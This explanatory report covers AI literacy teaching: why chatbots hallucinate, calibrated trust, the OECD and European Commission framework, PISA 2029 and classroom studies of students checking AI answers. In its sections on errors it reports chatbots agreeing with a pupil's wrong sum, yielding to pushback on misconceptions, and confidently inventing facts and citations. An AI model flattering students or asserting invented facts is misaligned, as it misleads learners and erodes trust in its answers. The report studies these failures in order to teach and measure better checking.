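# What AI literacy lessons teach about AI errors, and whether students then check

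## Why chatbots give wrong answers, and what well-judged trust means

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand AI systems, judge their output and use them responsibly. Schools and universities now teach it, largely because their students already use chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites surveys that put the share of university students who use them at close to 90 percent. The teaching usually includes a warning that chatbots can be wrong and that students should check the answers. It is less clear what would count as the warning working. A student can know that AI makes mistakes, say in a survey that she checks its answers, and still copy a wrong one into her homework. Rejecting wrong answers while keeping the right ones is a separate and harder skill.

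### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train to predict text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps several hundred times to write a page of prose.

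The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on human ratings. Then they build the model into a product, which may include web search. Search adds retrieved pages to the model's input, but the model still generates its answer token by token, and no step in that process checks whether a sentence is true.

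A chatbot's wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format. These answers were hallucinations, the usual term for false or invented statements that an AI system presents as fact.

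Kalai and colleagues also estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pre-training, the model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20 percent. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

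Post-training could teach a model to output "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the test instructions and penalizing errors to match. With a threshold of 90 percent, for example, each error would lose nine points, so a guess below the threshold would lose points on average. Training on human ratings also discourages admissions of uncertainty, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

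Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for everything else. Both claims can be true, since that program would be too limited for most people to want as a chatbot.

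The wording of a chatbot's answer gives readers little help in judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with explanations from three models, now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, readers had rated the right one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The gap between readers' ratings and the internal probabilities narrowed when the wording matched those probabilities ("I am not sure that the answer is..."), so the probabilities contain some useful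 information that the usual wording leaves out.

### The errors a student meets

The chatbot errors that students report are mostly invented facts and citations. Shoufan and Esmaeil, who questioned 63 computer engineering students, suspect this is because such errors are easy to catch, while subtler ones go unnoticed. Citations can also be subtly wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply missing references. Many of the references were invented, and when the paper did exist, about half of the author lists were wrong, typically with a real first author followed by invented co-authors. A student who looks up the title finds a real paper and may well stop checking. Web search does not eliminate invented sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting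 and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten systems with web search had probably never existed.

Faulty reasoning is harder to spot because each step sounds plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is coffee, but a model without a reasoning stage answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line, explaining that a white cube appears dark once it is in the coffee. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps first, which helps a lot, but their answers still aren't safe to copy. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. Eleven students found all three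 and seven found none. One student reported solving the problem independently, getting the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and being unsure how to go on.

Chatbots give outdated information because their training text stops at a cut-off date, and without a search they have nothing later to draw on. The effect shows up in the citations they generate. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 28 percent of generated citations dated 2000 were invented, rising to 99 percent of those dated 2025.

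Bias means errors that lean to one side or affect some people more than others. Models can repeat misconceptions common in their training text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they perform worse in languages that are rare in that text. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI tutors treat students from different demographic groups alike, including whether they notice a student's mistakes. A single student can hardly detect bias, because it shows only when someone compares many answers.

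Chatbots also sometimes agree with a student's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. In an example from *EduWild* (2026), a pupil writes that 7 × 8 = 54, and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done." Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how often this happens under pressure. They scripted dialogues in which a student states a misconception, then pushes back against the reply by citing class notes, pleading not to be told "I'm wrong", or using jargon from a more advanced field. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14 percent of the dialogues. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to notes and pleas, and Claude to jargon. Because the dialogues were artificial, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real classrooms, but it does show why asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor check. Verification means testing an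 answer against something independent of it, such as a source, a calculation or a run of the code. Yet 30 percent of the checking methods that Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described consisted of going back to the same model.

### Accepting, rejecting and calibrated trust

An answer can be right or wrong, and a student can accept or reject it.

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
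| **AI answer is right** | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good decision |

Most of the attention goes to over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, but there is also under-reliance, which is rejecting output that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis because it came from an AI, with possibly fatal results. The harm to a student is usually smaller, such as wasting time or replacing a sound explanation with a worse one.

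The goal between the two is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) takes the term from the automation researchers Lee and See. A student with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's answer about a common French verb but look up every item in a reading list it provides.

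An invented example shows how well-judged trust differs from plain scepticism. A chatbot gives 100 answers, and 10 of them are wrong. Student A accepts everything. Student B has heard that chatbots make mistakes and rejects 30 answers at random. Student C picks the 30 answers that look most doubtful, checks them, finds 8 errors and rejects only those. The table also repeats the calculation for a better chatbot that gives 2 wrong answers in 100. Those figures are averages over many such batches and assume that C still catches four errors in five.

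| | 10 wrong: right kept | 10 wrong: wrong kept | 2 wrong: right kept | 2 wrong: wrong kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts all | 90 | 10 | 98 | 2 |
| B rejects 30 at random | 63 | 7 | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| C checks 30, rejects the errors found | 90 | 2 | 98 | 0.4 |

B is more sceptical than A, but one in ten of B's remaining answers is wrong, the same rate as A's, because B threw away 27 right answers along with 3 wrong ones. Only C is better calibrated, which took both checking answers and knowing which ones to check. If C had checked 30 answers picked at random, just as carefully, C would have found only 3 errors and kept 7. Knowing the overall error rate doesn't help with that choice. A student who gives every answer a 90 percent chance of being right is correct on average but can't tell which ten to drop. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study did badly with the prose alone, so the type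 of question is probably a better clue, and a lesson can teach it.

With the better chatbot, B's habit makes little sense, because it now loses 49 right answers for every wrong one it avoids, up from 9. C now makes about 19 checks for every error found, up from 4. A, who checks nothing, ends up with only 2 wrong answers. Real chatbots are moving roughly in this direction. The press release for the safety report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes hallucinations as having become less common. In some settings errors are already very rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in British classrooms reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, and found factual errors in five. A pupil would have to check about 700 messages like these to find one mistake,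 and few pupils would keep that up. So a lesson that teaches only "trust it less" becomes less useful as chatbots improve. Advice to check where a chatbot is likely to fail, and where an error would hurt, should stay useful for longer.

### What students say and what they do

To find out whether a lesson worked, researchers can ask students what they know or do (a self-report measure, with items such as "I check the answers I get from AI") or observe what students do with right and wrong AI answers (a behavioural measure).

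Students' questionnaire answers can differ from how they actually rely on a chatbot, even when every student is honest. Students can't report errors they never noticed, so a student who misses most of them may sincerely believe that she catches them all. A questionnaire also asks about a general habit, while students decide whether to rely on a chatbot one answer at a time, perhaps just before a deadline. And after a lesson on checking, students know which reply the teacher hopes for. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that trust and use don't always match, because people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

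In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and stated reliance accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures. In a French school experiment, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports did not predict how they handled the AI or how well they did. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) supports using questionnaires to measure subjective things such as confidence, but not schools treating the scores as proof of skill.

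A test of students' behaviour has to mix right and wrong answers, because if all the answers are wrong, a student who rejects everything gets full marks. Researchers also have to count the results for right and wrong answers separately, because a single total can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of good decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent). The gain came from following right advice more often, which is useful but does not show that participants had become better at spotting errors.

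In most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants also answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer, and may then change their own. Without that first answer, researchers could mistake a student who already knew the right answer for one who had judged well in trusting the AI. This procedure is somewhat less realistic, since students at home often ask the chatbot before thinking about the question.

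A test of a lesson also needs a comparison group of similar students who take the same test without having had the lesson, ideally with students assigned to the two groups at random. Students gain experience with chatbots on their own, and the chatbots change from month to month, so a class may do better in June than in January for reasons unrelated to the lesson. Almost anyone will look more carefully at an answer ten minutes after hearing that chatbots make things up, so some of the testing has to happen weeks later, during ordinary work and without a reminder, to show whether the habit has lasted.

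## The OECD and European Commission framework for schools

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, which the European Commission and the OECD published on 18 June 2026, is an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation best known in education for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. The framework lists 19 competences, which are things students should understand and be able to do, and gives sample classroom activities for each. One competence is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output. As written, this is close to calibrated trust, because a student can fail at it by accepting too much or by rejecting too much.

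### Who wrote it and what changed after the draft

CodeAI, an American nonprofit formerly called Code.org, supported the work, and the European Commission and OECD's *A Common Effort to Advance AI Literacy* lists twelve contributing experts from Europe, North America and Uruguay. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* calls the framework a common reference and encourages schools to adapt it. Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, a blog summary of the full document, reports that the framework is expressly non-binding. Its influence therefore depends on ministries, publishers and teachers choosing to use it.

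The competences fall into four domains. The seven in Engage with AI cover recognising AI, judging its output and understanding its biases and energy use. The other three domains have four competences each. Create with AI covers developing one's own ideas with AI tools, Manage AI covers dividing work between people and AI, and Shape AI covers examining how AI systems work and proposing improvements.

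The European Commission and OECD published the draft framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), in May 2025. It had 22 competences, each with one activity for primary school and one for secondary school, and its last domain was called Designing AI. The final version instead has basic, intermediate and advanced expectations, with an activity for each, and Rostan notes that these levels are not tied to particular ages. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, according to Rowe (2026) in the launch statement, also titled *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. In *From Draft to Dialogue*, Finnegan (2025) says their requests included "healthy skepticism" and more reflection by students on their own use of AI. The final version has a new competence on monitoring AI use throughout a piece of work.

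The competence on whether to accept, revise or reject AI output is worded almost the same in the draft and the final version, but its history activity changed. In the draft, students asked a language model about historical events and checked its replies against reliable sources. In the final version, the teacher gives them the AI-generated accounts. A class can now do the activity without a chatbot, as many schools will have to. But students no longer practise doubting answers to their own questions, as they would have to do at home.

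### Accept, revise or reject

| Level | What students should be able to do | Classroom activity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Understand why AI output needs checking and know how to check it | Compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught |
| Intermediate | Check output for accuracy and relevance, using trusted sources and the needs of the task | Plan a tourist's visit to their hometown and look up AI-generated restaurant tips in other sources |
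| Advanced | Judge output and justify accepting, revising or rejecting it | Check rival AI-generated accounts of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for one of them |

All three activities involve full verification because students compare the AI output with something independent of it. This is better than asking the same chatbot again, as some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students did.

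Teachers would need to watch for a weakness in the maths activity, because comparing a solution with the taught method doesn't show whether the solution is right. If a class has learned to solve quadratic equations by factorising and the AI tool completes the square, both methods work, and a pupil who rejects the tool's solution because the method is unfamiliar has practised under-reliance. The tool could also follow the taught method and make an arithmetic error. Putting the answer back into the original equation would catch that error, and it would also confirm a correct answer reached by an unfamiliar method.

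The restaurant activity is the best designed of the three. Students look for tips that are out of date, inaccurate or invented, which they can check in a minute or two, before they judge for themselves whether a visitor would like the place. A group might keep four tips out of six, correct the opening hours of another and drop a restaurant that never existed, so students benefit from accepting good tips as well as rejecting bad ones. However, errors are easier to spot here than when students ask a chatbot about things they don't know, as they usually do. They know their hometown, so a fake restaurant on a familiar street looks odd at once.

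Historical accounts can differ in emphasis without any of them being false, so the advanced activity is good practice in revising an account, for example by correcting a date and keeping the rest. Students also have to give reasons. But picking the best of several accounts is easier than judging the single answer a student normally sees at home, because students can check the points where the accounts disagree.

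A later companion guide for teachers covers six subject areas. Media & Learning's *OECD releases cross-subject guide for teaching AI Literacy* describes the guide's language arts example, in which students read a difficult text, generate an AI summary and compare it with their own notes before deciding whether to accept, revise or reject it. The exercise works only if students read the text first, because a student who uses the summary to avoid the reading has nothing to judge it by.

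### Describing AI accurately and deciding whether to use it

Another competence in the Engage with AI domain is describing AI systems without giving them human traits. At the basic level, students discuss why phrases such as "AI thinks" are misleading, and they look for better ones. At the intermediate level, they make a poster, video or podcast to correct a myth, such as the idea that AI is always right. At the advanced level, they compare the design features that make AI tools seem human or friendly.

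Knowing that a chatbot generates likely text could lead students to check even fluent answers. People who don't know something often hesitate or say so, and a student who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read person may wait for a similar signal. Steyvers and colleagues found that a chatbot's usual wording is a poor guide to whether it is right. But students who know how chatbots work may still not check their answers, and a class could make excellent posters about AI errors without anyone looking up a fact.

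The first competence under Manage AI is deciding whether to use AI at all. Beginners follow their teacher's guidance on matching tools to tasks, such as AI for summarising and a search engine for research. In the intermediate activity, each corner of the classroom stands for an answer: AI alone, AI as a helper, people alone, or undecided. The teacher names everyday tasks, and students walk to the corner they think fits, defend their choice, and switch if someone persuades them. Advanced students break essay writing into steps and decide which steps AI could help with, after consulting their school's rules. Rowe stresses that declining to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

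It can also save a lot of checking, because a student who would have to check every title on an AI's reading list might as well start with the library catalogue. The advanced expectation covers the complexity of the task, the need for human judgement and the ethics of using AI, but not how often the AI gets that kind of task wrong. A teacher could easily add that to the four-corners game.

### Do the activities train students to check unprompted?

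In the maths, restaurant and history activities, the teacher tells students that they are evaluating AI output. Students practise how to check an answer, but not how to notice that it needs checking or to stop and check it when they would rather finish. When they use a chatbot for homework, nobody has told them to look for errors, and an answer that needs checking looks like any other.

There is still a reasonable case for starting this way. Students can't make a habit of something they don't know how to do, and practice in several subjects might carry over into homework. The companion guide seems to aim at that with its examples across the curriculum. However, the competence pages cite no trial in which students who did these activities later checked more on their own.

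Two activities elsewhere in the framework are closer to ordinary work. In one, students divide a research project into steps, give some to AI and verify its claims independently. In the other, which belongs to the new monitoring competence, teams use AI to help make a public awareness campaign on a local issue, such as food waste. They set checkpoints in advance and pause at each to compare the AI output with their goals and their audience's needs. This checking helps them make something they care about, and they decide when to do it. The teacher still tells them to have checkpoints, but students could use that routine at home more easily than a worksheet on spotting errors.

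The official model lesson, the European Commission and OECD's *AI Literacy in Practice*, is less promising in this respect. It is a plan for one or two class periods in grades 7 to 10, in which students use generative AI to communicate a scientific concept. They write prompts, evaluate and improve the output, and cite sources. Afterwards the teacher asks them to describe one AI error they found and how they corrected it.

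That question applies only when the AI output contains an error. A student who carefully checked an entirely correct output has nothing to write, while a student who spotted one obvious mistake and missed three others can answer in full. There is no matching question about a claim that the student checked and kept. As chatbots improve, more students will find no errors, and some may start to "correct" things that were right. A simple fix would be to have students list five claims, how they checked each one, and whether it was right.

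A teacher could also test the habit of checking directly. Some weeks after the lesson, they could include several AI-generated passages, some right and some wrong, in the material for an ordinary assignment, without telling students it was a test. The number of errors students caught and the number of correct passages they rejected would measure unprompted checking better than any answer they gave during the lesson.

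### Which tasks is AI reliable on?

Students who know how to check AI answers also need to know which ones are worth checking, and the framework offers little help with that. The online version, the European Commission and OECD's *Interactive AILit Framework*, lists knowledge statements for the competence of deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI outputs. According to these statements, AI can recognize patterns, automate tasks and create content, but it lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality. The list also includes the points that generative AI can make fact and fabrication hard to tell apart and that the same input may produce different outputs.

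The framework's competences and knowledge statements contain no error rates and don't rank school tasks by risk, so they would not help a student guess that a chatbot is more likely to get a citation wrong than the spelling of a common word. "Content creation" covers both summarising a text the student has pasted in and producing a bibliography without any source text, which is far riskier. The closest the framework comes to ranking tasks by risk is the basic activity that pairs AI with summarising and search engines with research.

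The omission seems deliberate, or at least consistent with the draft's aims, which included identifying knowledge and skills that will stay relevant as AI changes. A list of what chatbots get wrong would need constant revision, and an outdated list could teach students to distrust something that has become reliable. But some weaknesses last longer than others, such as the trouble models without search have with rare facts and recent events.

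Students could also test for themselves which subjects a chatbot is more reliable on. One competence under Shape AI is evaluating AI systems with defined criteria and test cases. A class could apply this by asking a chatbot 20 questions from a chapter they have already studied and 20 about local history, then marking the answers and comparing the error rates. The framework's activities for that competence involve a music recommender, a word puzzle and proposals for new AI tools. No activity applies the method to the chatbots that students use for schoolwork.

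### UNESCO's framework and compulsory lessons

UNESCO published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *See Think Wonder with AI Competency frameworks* (2026), students progress through three levels (understand, apply and create) in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. This makes twelve blocks, with titles such as "human accountability", "safe and responsible use" and "architecture design".

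Several of the competences in UNESCO's grid could cover judging an AI answer, but none has it in its title, and a quarter of the grid is about designing AI systems. The draft framework from the Commission and the OECD draws on UNESCO's work but makes judging AI output a separate competence, with activities a teacher could use immediately. This makes it better than UNESCO's for the narrow purpose of getting students to check AI answers.

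Both documents are voluntary, but some authorities require AI lessons. Beijing's education commission announced in March 2025 that the city's primary and secondary schools would teach at least eight hours of AI a year from that September. Unlike guidance, a minimum number of hours guarantees time for AI lessons, but a school could fill all eight hours with coding and image recognition and spend none on checking AI output.

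### The PISA 2029 assessment

The OECD plans to test some of these skills in many countries through the 2029 round of PISA, which will include an assessment called Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL). Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, describes an hour of tasks followed by a brief survey. MAIL won't cover the whole framework, because students' thinking about training data and design decisions is hard to capture in a large-scale test.

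*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) is the first draft of the test's design. It lists five competences, and the expert group recommends giving a quarter of the time to "analyse and evaluate", the one closest to accepting, revising or rejecting AI output. In an hour, that is about 15 minutes, which must also cover advertisements, news and other media made by people. The details may change after a pilot study and a field trial.

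Some of the proposed tasks are better suited than others to testing whether students can recognise AI errors. In "Flag the Ad/AI", students look at images, decide whether each is an advertisement or AI-generated, and explain why. Recognising that AI made something is a different skill from recognising that it is wrong. An AI-generated diagram of the heart may be accurate, and a student who marks down everything AI produces would misjudge it. Another proposed task, in which students separate accurate from erroneous output by an AI text generator, is much more suitable, provided that the OECD reports separately how often students accept erroneous output and how often they reject accurate output. In "Avoiding Online Traps", one possible response is that the information is safe to accept, so students who distrust everything would not necessarily get full marks.

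Vargas-Madriz and colleagues warn that students' answers to a multiple-choice question about an abstract situation may differ from what they would really do. They therefore also want longer tasks in which students work in a simulated online environment and choose their own tools and actions. The software could then record whether a student opens a new tab and searches for a second source before using a claim. If the instructions don't mention checking, this would measure whether students check unprompted, at least during the task.

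Even so, students in an exam room know that their judgement is being tested. The questions are not their own, and they have no friends waiting online or essay deadline to meet. A single sitting also can't show whether they behave the same way months later. The survey may add scales on students' attitudes to AI and their exposure to AI lessons, but these rely on self-reporting.

With the exposure scale, the OECD could compare students who have had AI lessons with students who haven't. Higher scores among those who had the lessons would be weak evidence that the lessons worked, since schools that offer them may differ in many other ways. The 2025 round raises a similar problem. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) links higher performance with not using AI but doesn't show which leads to the other.

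Low scores in 2029 would be easier to interpret than high ones, because a student who can't find the error in an AI answer with a browser open and nothing else to do is unlikely to find it during homework. Students who can find the error may or may not check AI answers at home.

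## Lessons that show students a chatbot's mistakes

*Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), describes an instructor asking an AI tool to "create a map of the world" in front of teachers and principals in Charleston County, South Carolina, on 22 July 2026. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. Dozens of other countries had misspelled or gibberish names. The audience gasped and laughed. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, runs AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools write AI policies and trains teachers and students. She recommended the exercise to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

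The district, which has 50,000 students, also has a course for middle and high schoolers. It covers familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, and shows that the reply may confidently cite studies that don't exist. It advises students to "always verify any factual information you get from GenAI, especially for your classwork."

Anyone who has looked at an atlas can see that the map is wrong, but students can't tell from the wording that a study is made up. The map's mistakes are also in its drawing and lettering, and a student who asks a chatbot to list the countries of Africa will probably get a good list. So the map may show a child that computers can make silly mistakes, but it gives no practice at the kind of checking that homework needs. The research paper example could give that practice if students have to look for the studies themselves.

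Utah trains teachers on a larger scale. Gecker and Bynum report that Matt Winters, the state education board's AI specialist, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. The training starts with how AI works and covers bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then go on to learn about particular tools. A team of eight travelled the state and held over 150 sessions, using a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider.

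Kristina Yamada, the board's digital technology specialist, suggests telling younger children that "a robot can lie." They will remember it, but under the Commission and OECD framework, students should learn to question that sort of phrase. Yamada says older students can use ChatGPT to write computer code, but they need to be able to fix the program when it stops working. This is better advice, because a program's failure to run is evidence independent of the chatbot.

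Gecker and Bynum give no figures on whether students in either place now check more.

### Ready-made lessons

Schools can also download lessons. Day of AI, a set of free classroom materials from MIT, has reached more than two million students, according to MIT RAISE's *2025 Day of AI Impact Report* (2025). Four lessons from other providers deal directly with AI errors: Common Sense Education's *How to SIFT with AI* (2026); AI for Education's *Hallucination Detective*; Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, from Stanford's CRAFT project; and Samsung's *Verify information from AI-generated outputs*. Two of them teach lateral reading, which means judging a source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it.

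| Lesson | Errors shown | Checking taught | When to trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Education, 45 minutes, grades 9–12 | An AI-written article with real-looking sources | Stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims to the original (SIFT) | AI can help with checking if students confirm its output at the original source |
| AI for Education, 90 minutes, grades 7–12 | A real case, then errors that students find themselves | Designing a test for a chatbot and fact-checking its answers | Not among the aims |
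| Mah, 60 minutes | Mistakes in answers from chatbots and AI search engines | Lateral reading | Not among the aims |
| Samsung, 60 minutes, grades 6–12 | Articles that an LLM invented, alongside real ones | Lateral reading, then the same check on sources for a current project | Not stated, but students have to recognise the real articles |

Common Sense Education's lesson also has students look for evidence against a claim they would like to be true, which is a good habit with or without AI. The lesson is one of more than twenty in *AI Literacy Lessons for Grades 6–12*, and most of the others cover topics such as friendship with chatbots, deepfakes and facial recognition. A school could use several of them without teaching students to check a chatbot's answers. *Designed to Feel Human* comes close, since students discuss why chatbots agree with them and sound sure of themselves.

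In *Hallucination Detective*, students try to make a chatbot fail and then give a short presentation on the risks. Trying to make it fail should teach them something about where errors occur. But because the students are looking for errors, a class that presents only the errors it finds will have a poor idea of how common they are. The teacher could have students also report the questions the chatbot answered correctly.

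Samsung's lesson looks the most promising because a student who calls everything fake gets the real articles wrong. Students also use the skill straight away on work they were doing anyway. Its weakness is that it covers only one kind of error, wholly invented articles.

None of the four has a stated aim of teaching students which kinds of question a chatbot usually gets right. Other materials tell students to check everything. A PBS lesson plan (2025) has the teacher ask, "Why should you always verify what a generative AI tool created?" The suggested answer is that hallucinations and misinformation can occur. A Brookings tip sheet for parents (2026) recommends checking AI information against at least three other reliable sources before using it. A homework assignment with ten facts would then require at least thirty lookups. Hardly any student will do that many, and the rule doesn't help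 a student who has time for only five decide what to check.

### What students did after seeing errors

*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) describes lessons in which 109 sixteen-year-olds at three Greek high schools spent about eight hours over three days learning about and using ChatGPT-5. Only 34 had used this kind of chatbot before. The students used it to write CVs, summarise documents and videos, and make quizzes. Sivenas also showed them questions about science, history and geography that ChatGPT-5 was already known to get wrong. The students asked the chatbot the same questions, looked up the right answers, and then searched for errors on a topic they chose themselves.

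On the questionnaire at the end, students averaged 3.24 out of 5 for attitudes to AI and 3.09 out of 7 for anxiety about learning to use it. The questionnaire didn't cover whether they check answers. There was no questionnaire beforehand and no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell from the scores what effect the errors had.

In interviews with 36 volunteers, many students said that from now on they would mainly ask ChatGPT about things they already knew something about, so that they could tell when it was wrong. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". It takes little effort and is better than nothing, but it rules out the questions for which a chatbot is most useful, and a student who only partly remembers a topic may not notice when an answer is partly wrong. Seven of the 36 still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning what it told them. The interviews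 were short and took place at the end of the three days, and Sivenas didn't observe whether students later did what they said they would.

One detail from the interviews strongly supports showing students real errors. All twenty-one students who doubted ChatGPT's accuracy had read the notice under the prompt box that it can make mistakes. Twenty of them thought the notice was about calculations, but they had been using the chatbot for facts.

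In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded what students did before and after a lesson on hallucinations. They taught the two-and-a-half-hour lesson in an American university's summer course for high-school students, 19 of whom took part in the study. Before the course, all 19 agreed that chatbots can produce false information. Before the lesson, the students answered four questions about recent events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour, and found ten links to support one side of a debate. They worked on a web page that logged their actions and offered them chatbots without web search, though they could also use other tools. After the lesson, they did both tasks again with new questions.

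| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted an unchecked AI answer about recent events | 9 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Students who handed in at least one source that didn't exist | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

Three of the four students who still handed in non-existent sources had checked their answers about recent events in the same session. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the class had gone over the right answers to the first set of questions, so students who had trusted the chatbot found out they were wrong. One of them switched to Google and explained, "Last time, LLM lied to me." By contrast, nobody had told the students which of their links were dead. Second, checking ten links is more work than looking up two facts.

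The group was small and keen, there was no comparison class, and the second test came straight after the lesson. Still, the results suggest that being caught out by an error affects students more than watching a teacher's example, and that the effect may not carry over to a different kind of error, even on the same afternoon.

In the first round, students also checked more often when the reply mentioned a limit on the chatbot's knowledge or advised checking (6 times out of 10) than when it simply stated an answer (3 out of 16). Relying on such cues is reasonable, but it fails when the chatbot states a wrong answer confidently, which is the kind of error the lesson was about.

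### Useful doubt or general distrust

Teachers have good reason to show students a chatbot's errors. It takes a few minutes and a projector, and it shows students that the chatbot makes mistakes, which they can't learn from its style. The Greek students misread the notice, which suggests that a concrete example can convey what a general warning doesn't.

The main worry is that students will learn to distrust everything. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, the review by Haritz and colleagues, describes novices as prone to rejecting AI output entirely, and people with moderate AI literacy as having the best-calibrated trust. If that is right, a first lesson that shows only errors would reinforce beginners' distrust. Li's students, most of whom used chatbots often, tended instead to accept AI output.

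People also react very differently to the same sort of evidence. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small drop and 31 percent a large one. Some in the last group hadn't known about hallucinations and apparently lost their trust when they saw an example during the survey. In a class of thirty, one striking error might leave half the students' trust unchanged and lead several to reject the chatbot altogether.

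Lessons can lower students' trust in LLMs even when instructors acknowledge the models' strengths. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed physics students at Virginia Tech, nearly all first-years, before and after two classes on how LLMs work and affect learning. The instructors didn't play down the models' abilities and sometimes pointed out how accurate they are on introductory physics. Yet the share of students who thought that LLMs solve problems better than the average physics student fell from 54 to 32 percent. One student wrote, "I didn't know they were probability machines!"

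That new opinion is probably less accurate than the old one. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, already performed at expert level on a standard mechanics test. But the students' opinion of AI didn't fall in every respect, since about 80 percent said in both surveys that LLMs solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. The surveys were anonymous and fewer students took the second one, so part of the change may come from differences in who answered.

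The other worry is that students learn to spot only glaring errors. No study here tests that directly, but Li's results make it plausible, because even a lesson that covered invented citations helped students much less with links than with facts. A student who has learned to expect errors like "Sopth" may well be less careful when everything is spelled correctly.

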